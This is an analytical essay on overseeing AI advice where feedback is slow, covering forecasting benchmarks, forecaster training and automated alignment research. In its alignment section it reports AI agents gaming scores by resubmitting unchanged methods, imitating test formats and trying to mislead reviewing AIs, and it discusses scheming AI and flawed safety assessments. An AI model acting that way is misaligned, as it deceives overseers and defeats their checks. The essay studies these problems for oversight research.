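Catalini and colleagues' economic model resembles the one above in some ways. The cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the cost of checking the result stays high because it depends on people's time and on how long feedback takes. Some tasks are therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and Catalini and colleagues expect companies to automate many of them anyway because it is profitable. In their model, cost limits checking, whereas a ministry with a twenty-year plan couldn't buy the outcomes at any price before they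 happen. The two limits can also act together. A company with 784 outcomes on file gets no benefit from them if it can't afford to have anyone score them.

### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that the score measures what matters. The ministry might collect thousands of outcomes on next month's gas price and learn which adviser predicts it better, but it wants to know which adviser gives sounder advice on building reactors. Suppose the two skills have a correlation of 0.5 across advisers and both follow a bell curve. Then even an endless record of gas-price forecasts would identify the better adviser on reactors only two times in three. If the two skills were unrelated, the record would be no better than tossing a coin. The "no limit" in the tables therefore applies only when the outcome check covers the whole job, as a proof checker does for a theorem whose statement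 people understand.

A score also measures only an adviser's average accuracy, so an official who knows that one AI is more accurate than another still can't tell whether today's plan is one of its bad ones. This may not matter much for routine decisions, since following the better adviser will lead to better results over time. But when a country makes a decision only once in a generation, the official still has to evaluate the plan itself.

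In the model, inspection can become useless but never harmful. If training on approval has taught an AI to hide its faults, plans that read well could be worse than average, and officials would do better to ignore their impressions. The shoppers' immediate ratings in the experiment by Liang and colleagues came close to being this misleading.

The assumption that inspection strength falls steadily is also a guess. In the games that Engels and colleagues studied, a more able opponent was not always harder to oversee. If inspection stays strong until AI is far ahead and then drops sharply, oversight in slow fields could last much longer than the table suggests. The results also depend on the values of 4 and 2.8. If a ministry skipped the formal test and accepted a 98 per cent chance of picking the better adviser, it would need a total strength of only about 2. With no outcomes, it could then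 tolerate a lead of 0.69, almost twice the 0.36 in the table.

### Why failures in fast fields come to light first

Counting failures is not a reliable substitute for modelling, because a mistake can't be counted until someone discovers it, and people discover mistakes sooner where feedback is fast. Software could therefore produce more reports of harmful AI mistakes than strategy even if oversight isn't failing in software first.

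Suppose oversight of strategy fails at the start of year 1 and oversight of software at the start of year 3, and overseers then miss 100 serious errors a year in each field. A software error comes to light after a month, and a strategic error after four years. By the end of year 5, overseers have missed 500 strategic errors and 300 software errors, but only 100 of the strategic errors have come to light, compared with about 292 of the software errors. The first software error also came to light almost two years before the first strategic one. Anyone judging by the known errors would wrongly conclude that oversight of software failed first and missed more errors.

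Epidemiologists met the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they estimated how long infected people took to develop symptoms. People infected just before the data ended were included only if their symptoms came quickly. Overton, Stage and colleagues (2020), in *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, got an average of 3.49 days from the raw data and 4.69 days after correcting for the missing slow cases. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* gives the example of a sample of people who had died by 5 April 2020. Anyone in it whose symptoms began on 31 March must have died in less than five days, so the time from symptoms to death would look shorter than it was.

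Overton and colleagues explain that rapid growth makes the bias worse because most cases are then recent. The same would happen with AI advice. If its use doubled every year and the error rate stayed the same, people would know of roughly 94 per cent of the errors that take a month to surface, but only about 3 per cent of those that take five years.

Some errors never surface. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six hurdles an incident must clear before it appears in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and record it. Then the record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to meet the database's definition. Sudden, dramatic harms to people who speak English are the most likely to get through, and slow, diffuse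 harms are the least likely. Because the chances multiply, an incident with a 90 per cent chance at each hurdle has a 53 per cent chance of being counted, while one with a 50 per cent chance at each has less than a 2 per cent chance.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and what companies disclose to investors, similarly warns that databases built on news coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies. The counts also don't separate how dangerous AI is from how much people use it. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend estimating use separately and refusing to classify a trend when there is too little evidence.

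The mistakes found in policy work are often the ones that are quick to check. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes advice to a Canadian provincial government on a shortage of nurses and doctors. The advice cited several studies that did not exist, under the names of real researchers. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reports a similar accusation, involving as many as 15 invented citations and case studies. Anyone can look up a reference in a few minutes, but it could take years to learn whether a plan for recruiting nurses works. When invented references were found in one of Deloitte's Australian reports, the firm said that the findings and recommendations were unaffected, a claim that would take much longer to check than the references.

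A fair count would include only work old enough for both fast and slow errors to have appeared. If strategic errors take five years to appear, that means comparing software and strategic advice from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released.

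## What does the record of AI forecasters show?

On the slow-feedback view, long-range forecasting should be among the first fields where oversight fails. But nearly all the AI forecasts that researchers have scored came due within weeks or months. On these short-range questions, AI roughly caught up with the best human forecasters in 2026, and people can still tell which AI forecasters are good because they can soon score their forecasts. Those scores are much less informative about long-range forecasts, such as one of electricity demand in 2046.

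### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) explains, half of the test's questions are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates using public records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or forecast them. Market questions more often concern one-off events, so they depend less on looking up how often something has happened before.

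A new system must wait 50 days before it joins the main leaderboard, so that enough of its forecasts can be scored. If a ministry replaced its model every six months, 50 days would be over a quarter of the time it used each one. A preliminary leaderboard gives results after about ten days, but only for dataset questions.

The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered once, in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the Institute has to adjust for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, explains that on market questions the Institute subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 market questions and the market scored 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173 (lower is better).

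In July 2026 the Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is irrelevant or outdated, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

The Institute tested whether each system's overall accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two forecasters were equally good, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05 before calling a gap real. The tests therefore found no clear differences, but they could have missed small ones.

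AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, the first named AI system to do so. However, the Institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a separate contest called FutureEval, in which AI bots compete against ten professional forecasters ("Pros") chosen for their strong records on the site. All the questions resolve within a few months. A typical question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file to sell shares by a certain date.

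Metaculus combines the ten best bots' forecasts into a team forecast and does the same for the Pros. To score the bot team on a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column below translates each average score into an example in which the Pros gave 60 per cent to the right answer. The results come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and from the earlier *FutureEval Spring Results*.

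| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | If the Pros gave 60%, the bots gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (implied by the p-value) | 60% |

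The teams answered 93 of the same questions in the second quarter of 2025 and 99 in spring 2026. The gap between them nearly closed over that time. The summer gap of 0.26 points is far too small to show that the Pros were better (two-sided p = 0.935).

There are too few questions to show that the teams are equal, either. With scores as spread out as they were in the spring, confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, according to the formula for comparing two advisers. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many would take more than five years, and the bots would have changed completely by then.

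Individual Pros still did well. In the spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot. In the summer, four did.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI compete on the same leaderboard. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Cup in late August. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup, but describes the results as more like an exhibition than a strict contest. A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

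### Is the human benchmark fair?

In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the parity claim. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check most of its objections against other evidence.

The first objection was that AI keeps improving while the human score dates from 2024. The adjustment for difficulty assumes that a forecaster with a given margin over the market in 2024 would have a similar margin on later questions. This could fail if the market is easier to beat on some questions than on others. Dominus found that forecasters generally did best relative to the market when its price was near 50 per cent. But correcting for the mix of questions only changed the superforecasters' margin from 0.0173 to 0.0179. A harder problem is that markets may have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders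 now use AI. If so, matching the superforecasters' 2024 margin would take more skill now than it did then.

FutureEval avoids the problem because the Pros and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December.

Good Judgment also pointed out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and did little updating, although discussion and revision are a large part of their method. The Pros in FutureEval had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots could see neither the forecasts nor the comments. The teams still came out almost level, so a lack of teamwork can't be the whole explanation. But three days is a short time for updating, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half, when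 they could use the latest news. Neither test shows how well a team of people would forecast if it followed a question for months.

The mix of questions is a more serious concern. Good Judgment noted that even some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend mainly on data. In the spring FutureEval results, the bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions (a score of 3.47) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). One would expect this pattern if AI's advantage lay in processing data. But there were only 27 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, and *FutureEval Spring Results* warns against reading much into the differences.

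Superforecasters raised the same concern in an earlier survey, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). They also said that if the Institute tests enough AI systems, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment added that most questions scored so far were short-range and had plenty of data, while the outcomes of the longer-range questions were not yet known.

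### Copying the market

An AI could also score well on market questions by copying the market's price instead of forecasting, because ForecastBench gives entrants the price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the Institute that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown; exact copying would give 1.

Dominus therefore compared 527 entrants with the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did reliably worse than the price and none did reliably better. This comparison is slightly harsh, because entrants received the ten-day-old price but were scored against the more accurate price on the day the forecasts were due. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard failed to beat the score for copying the older price.

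Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 for their margins. Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark, but less convincing for Cassi's system. The Institute singled it out because it was doing so well on the same leaderboard, and the best of hundreds of entrants has probably been lucky.

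An ordinary model can forecast much better when it is given the market price. ForecastBench ran its baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, reaches a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It also finds that superforecasters added far more information than the models did, though it had human forecasts from only one round.

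Human forecasters use market prices too. The superforecasters saw them in 2024, and one justified a forecast by saying the market's 36 per cent was about right. The important difference is how well a forecaster can do when the market is wrong or doesn't exist. The Financial Times tested an AI on past decisions about US interest rates and found that it did about as well as the market. According to Good Judgment, the AI's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

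FutureEval is better evidence that AI can forecast without copying market prices, because its standard instructions to bots include background information and news but no price. Some bots may still have found relevant prices online. Most questions in a twenty-year energy plan would have no active market with prices to copy.

### Choosing a forecaster by its scores

These disputes concern whether AI is better than people. For an overseer, the more practical question is whether scores can identify good AI forecasters in time to use them. FutureEval provides fairly direct evidence, because Metaculus picks the ten bots for its team using questions that the Pros don't answer, and then tests the team on other questions.

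In the summer, the ten chosen bots almost matched the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus had chosen the ten by their scores on a different set of questions, so nobody needed to read the bots' reasoning or forecast better than they did. If the best bots become much better than the Pros, Metaculus can still choose them this way, as the slow-feedback view predicts for a field with fast feedback.

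The method couldn't rank the best bots precisely. In the spring, the top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 points on a scale that compares each bot with the others, but their confidence intervals were typically about 8.5 points wide. An official could confidently reject a poor bot, which is enough for many purposes, but would have little basis for choosing between the first and the fifth.

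Metaculus also asked its questions before anyone knew the answers. Several earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters relied on backtesting, which means asking a model about events that have already happened, so the model may have picked up hints about the outcome. Metaculus distrusts such results as proof of parity and encourages live tests instead, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

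### Training on questions that have come due

Developers can use the same outcomes to improve AI forecasters. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) collected news up to a chosen date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. The model being trained saw only the earlier news. A separate model searched later news for the answer, without seeing the forecast. The first model's reward was the natural logarithm of the probability it had given the actual outcome.

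If the model forecasts 80 per cent, it scores −0.22 when the event happens and −1.61 when it doesn't. An overconfident model therefore loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. As with the Brier score, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

For each question, the model produced four forecasts, each with its own reasoning. If the forecasts were 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent and the event happened, the last two scored above the average for the four, so training made the reasoning behind them more likely to recur and the reasoning behind the other two less likely. On a single question this may reward luck, since 60 per cent could have been the best estimate from the available news, and luck tends to cancel out only over many questions.

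Turtel and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions. On 293 questions from Metaculus, its Brier score improved by 27 per cent, from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error fell by about half. It had started from a low base, barely better than answering 50 per cent to every question. After training, it beat a model seven times its size that had not had this training, which scored 0.211. On 500 questions made in the same way as the training set, its Brier score improved by 19 per cent.

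Yes-or-no questions have a weakness as training material, because a model can guess right half the time for bad reasons. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They had AI write three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles, then removed those that were unclear, gave away the answer or were otherwise unsuitable, which left about 52,000. When they left in questions that hinted at the answer, training made the model worse at forecasting. With the full method, an 8-billion-parameter model became competitive with much larger commercial ones in both accuracy and calibration.

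Chandak and colleagues used old news because waiting for new events would be too slow. The answer to each training question has to come after the model's knowledge cutoff, since a model isn't forecasting an event if its existing training data includes the outcome. The answer also has to be available before the new training starts. The time between those two dates limits how far ahead the event in a training question can be.

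If a model's pretraining data ends 18 months before its forecasting training begins, the gap contains 18 separate one-month periods, six three-month periods or one full year, but no five-year period. Turtel and colleagues' questions ran from days to several weeks. To train on twenty-year forecasts this way, a developer would need a model with no data from the past two decades, and even then there would be few separate events to train on.

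Chandak and colleagues found that training made the model's long-term predictions much more consistent. Consistency is easy to check before the outcomes are known. For example, if a model gives a 30 per cent chance that a country will build a new reactor by 2035, it shouldn't give a 20 per cent chance that the country will do so by 2040. But predictions can pass every such test and still be inaccurate.

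### From next month to the next twenty years

There are reasons to expect some short-range skill to carry over to long-range forecasts. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is how much research it can do, since it can complete in half an hour analysis that would take a person a week. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents to answer one question. A system capable of this much research could also study how energy demand has changed in fifty countries and find patterns that planners have missed. Tetlock's 25-year study showed that some people can forecast slow developments without having practised at that range.

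But the information that helps most next month may be almost useless for 2046. Short-range questions also make it hard to tell who is good at forecasting the things that matter most over decades. Suppose a country has a 1 per cent chance each month of abandoning nuclear power for good. One adviser gives the right figure and another says 0.2 per cent. Their expected Brier scores for a single month differ by only 0.000064, and it would take roughly 4,850 independent monthly outcomes to show which was better.

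If the monthly risk stays the same for twenty years, the first adviser's figure implies a 91 per cent chance that the country abandons nuclear power, while the second's implies 38 per cent. A ministry deciding whether to build reactors would need to know which figure was right. A few hundred scores on short-range forecasts would hardly help it tell, even if each adviser reasoned the same way about short and long ranges.

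The habit of betting on no change may make this worse. In the spring tournament, 67 per cent of the yes-or-no questions ended in a no. Metaculus told bots in its standard instructions that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound for an event due by April but could be poor for anything that is changing fast or has twenty years to change.

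### Forecasting AI's own progress

Forecasters with excellent general records have often underestimated AI's rapid progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but describes AI progress as an anomaly for which the usual methods seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that include the Riemann hypothesis, that year. A 5 per cent forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.90.

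One such miss proves little, because one in twenty events given a 5 per cent chance should happen. But Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year, and points to a long list of other misses compiled by the writer Benjamin Todd. Alexander adds that some experts don't agree that there is a problem.

If Alexander is right, an official who chose advisers on AI by their general forecasting record would have picked people who underestimated AI. The choice would still have been sensible given the evidence available.

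All three groups in a recent survey probably expected AI to overtake superforecasters later than it will, but the superforecasters themselves were closest. Good Judgment reports that in the survey, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. By July, AI's score was statistically level with the superforecasters' score.

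Some earlier forecasts of AI progress were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a survey was close to the result on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the best model scored 40.7. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 62 per cent and the result was 82.

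The misses may also share a cause. If AI research speeds up, models score higher and famous problems are solved sooner, so many misses may be little more evidence of poor forecasting than a few. The misses show that a strong record on elections, interest rates and car deliveries doesn't always carry over to a subject where the pace of change is changing, though they don't prove that superforecasters are generally bad at forecasting technology. Energy policy could be another such subject if AI makes electricity demand grow much faster than before.

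The forecasting error on the Millennium Problems also became clear within months. Forecasters who notice they have been too cautious about AI can adjust, and others can check whether the new forecasts are better. If a ministry's adviser is making a similar mistake about energy demand in the 2040s, nobody can check the forecast until the reactors are running.

Only long-range forecasting therefore belongs on the slow-feedback view's list. To forecast next winter's gas price, the ministry can hold a contest among AI forecasters, drop the poor ones and repeat the contest when new models arrive, even if no official could match the winner. The ministry only has to learn the outcomes while it is still using the model, which in practice means within a few months. For demand in 2046, it would have to judge the winner's forecast by reading it, and the contest would give it very little evidence about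 whether to believe that forecast.

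## What does AI-run alignment research show about measurable and judgement-based work?

Feedback is quick in mathematics and slow in energy planning, but the two fields differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't isolate its effect. Alignment research allows a closer comparison. Some of its tasks produce a score within hours, such as training a small model to stop lying on a standard test. Others require judgement about systems nobody has built yet, such as deciding whether a future model will be safe to release. The same AI models now attempt both kinds of task.

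### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a measurable task. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters). These behaviours included deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

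Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read what the others had tried, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A second AI checked that the code matched the paper and didn't use test data or copy a stronger model's behaviour. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five public tests. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

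(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model answered honestly 40 per cent of the time before training and 85 per cent afterwards, it gained 45 of the 60 missing points, a share of 75 per cent. The researchers combined the shares from the different tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that did well on two tests and achieved nothing on a third scored zero. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

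The best methods closed between 26 per cent of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for exploiting loopholes in a goal). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods the researchers picked for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

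The contest favoured the agents, which could try about 150 methods for each failure and keep the best, while the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. But the agents' advantage came from the quick score, as the verifier's rule would predict. The score also made the work easy to supervise, since people could find out whether a method worked without first judging whether it was clever.

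People still had to check that the agents earned their scores honestly. A monitoring AI found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result, and one described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor can't show how much cheating it missed. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which an AI worker gamed the measure and a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice.

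The agents also had no target unless someone had already identified a failure and written a test for it. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no test because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Deciding which failures to look for takes judgement.

### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI could make one such judgement, picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

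The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident in their preference after the discussion. Baig and colleagues found that these preferences agreed 77 per cent of the time with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

The highest-scoring AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the preferred answer 60 per cent of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually produce a score between 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. None of the other 18 models was clearly better than chance. They included Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents that had beaten the 28 researchers. The lowest score, about 41 per cent, was still within the range expected from guessing.

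These results don't show that the models were wrong. TASTE compares AI judgements with expert opinion, which can be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects succeeded. A model might have scored below 50 per cent by chance, or because its preferences consistently differed from the researchers'.

The researchers also disagreed with one another. Before the discussions, any two of them who had not been paired preferred the same proposal only 53 per cent of the time. Suppose two researchers are equally accurate, each picks the better proposal with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then agree with probability

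a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53 per cent implies that each researcher was right about 62 per cent of the time. For the selected pairs, agreement of 77 per cent implies about 87 per cent. If the researchers share fashions or blind spots, they will agree more often without being right more often, so their true accuracy could be much lower than either figure.

Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement rose, from 59 to 68 per cent, only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researchers ended up strongly confident. An organisation that used these researchers to choose between AI-written proposals could therefore expect consistent answers in fewer than one case in five.

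Time pressure may explain some of the disagreement. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. One reader of *TASTE* thought neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. Fable 5's score did rise from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer.

Some of the models' mistakes had simpler causes. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although their instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one. When the models saw examples of the researchers' past preferences, they often looked for techniques that particular researchers liked. A model trained on such preferences could learn much more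 about the judges than about research.

### Judgement with a measured result

AI does much better at research judgement when its work can be scored by experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate AI wrote the code. Each attempt could last up to five days.

Sherburn measured a model's "taste" for experiments by how much computing it needed to match an expert's result. A model that needed half as much as the expert had twice the expert's taste. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard by a factor of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average expert attempt.

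Choosing a good experiment is a fuzzy skill in Bowkis and colleagues' sense, because nobody can write down complete rules for it. But the final result has a clear score, even though the steps leading to it don't. The models in TasteVal could also see how each experiment turned out before choosing the next, whereas the models in TASTE had to judge a project from its description. And the TasteVal models didn't have to decide which problem was worth solving, which was much of what the reviewers in TASTE had to consider.

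Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, studied that larger choice without relying on reviewers. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions people took but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This measure has a different weakness, since a good idea that no human researcher had would count as a miss.

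### How sound studies can add up to a wrong conclusion

A developer has to decide whether a new AI is safe enough to release. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call the document that supports this decision an overall safety assessment. It gives an estimate of the probability that the next AI isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.

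In one plan, each generation of AI agents does the research needed to assess whether the next is safe, and people hand over more of the work each time. Even if no agent tries to deceive anyone, the plan could fail because the agents and their reviewers make mistakes that neither notices. An error in one assessment could put a dangerous AI in charge of the research for the next.

When agents are trained on human approval, the errors that remain in their work tend to be those that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect other features of AI-run research to make this worse. Agents can produce far more studies than people can read carefully, and some of those studies may rely on arguments that people can't follow. Agents may also start inventing their own measures of success. If an agent designs a flawed test of honesty, every later study that uses the test will inherit the flaw, and the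 agents' scores on it may keep improving.

Combining the studies can also go wrong, even if every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. They don't estimate the size of the error, but a simple calculation with invented numbers shows how large it could be.

Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking the AI is equally likely to be safe or scheming. If it is safe, all ten papers will be reassuring. If it is scheming, each paper has a 50 per cent chance of being reassuring, independently of the others. If all ten are reassuring, the chance that the AI is scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 per cent.

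Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. There is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers would be reassuring whatever the AI was like. The chance that a scheming AI would pass all ten is then

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the chance that this AI is scheming is about 9 per cent, more than ninety times the first estimate. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. Each paper may describe correctly what follows if the theory is true, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

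Human research has the same problem, but AI agents are likely to share more assumptions because they share training data and often an underlying model. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents tended to settle on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their attempts used the same approach from an earlier paper. This did no harm when a test could show whether the approach worked, but it would be a serious problem if reviewers counted the attempts as separate evidence of safety.

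The argument is still mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues point to errors in current AI research, but nobody has measured how often an overall safety assessment turns out to be wrong. They also accept that human judgement has often failed in science without stopping its progress. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to give up the idea, and science could recover because the mistake had done no terrible harm in the meantime.

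### Unsafe to check is different from slow to check

A mistaken safety assessment may be much harder to recover from. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient directly tests whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but reveals less about how it will affect a person. With a very capable AI, the direct test would be to release it and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

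A dangerous AI could cause serious harm on its first day in use, so the feedback might come quickly but too late to prevent that harm. The energy ministry, by contrast, must wait twenty years to learn whether it built the right number of reactors, but the country can survive having built one too many.

Griffin argues that this distinction could make alignment research harder to automate than research on making AI more capable, because alignment research may lack safe feedback. An idea for improving a model may be hard to judge on paper, but it will eventually lead to better or worse test scores. Even the value of a document about company culture may show up in profits. Feedback on such work can be rare, which is a separate problem, but Griffin thinks it affects both kinds of AI research about equally.

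This weakens one argument for the slow-feedback view. If developers can't check whether an AI is safe to release, it may be because the check itself is dangerous, and faster results wouldn't change that. A failure of oversight there would be weak evidence about oversight of national strategy, where most mistakes are slow to appear but survivable.

### Can measurable research help with the rest?

Carlsmith is more hopeful about using AI for this work. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists philosophy and futurism among the hardest subjects to evaluate, but argues that much alignment research is easier to evaluate because people can test it with experiments or formal proofs. AI agents could do a huge amount of this testable research first. Some of it would improve evaluation itself, by studying how well oversight methods work, how training on one task affects behaviour on another, and how to detect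 scheming. People could then use the improved methods to judge work that experiments can't settle.

Companies have commercial reasons to help, since they face similar problems in automating biology or their own AI research. Carlsmith also classifies research by how people can check it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, took a huge conceptual leap, but it made predictions that others could test.

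Later results support the first step of this plan. Besides the work on ten failures, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports an experiment on how well a strong model can learn from imperfect labels, a problem close to oversight. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the agents had closed 97 per cent of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on correct labels. But the researchers could measure progress because they had the correct labels. The result can't show whether the same methods work where nobody has those labels, which is the second step.

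One objection in the comments on Carlsmith's essay was that a reviewer can usually confirm a gap that an AI finds in a safety argument, but has no similar way to confirm the AI's report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that developers face the same difficulty when they ask an AI for ways to train models more efficiently, since they can test each suggestion but can't tell what better ones the AI overlooked. That is a good reply about efficiency, where missing an idea only costs money, but it is less reassuring about a safety argument, where the missing consideration could be the reason not to release the model.

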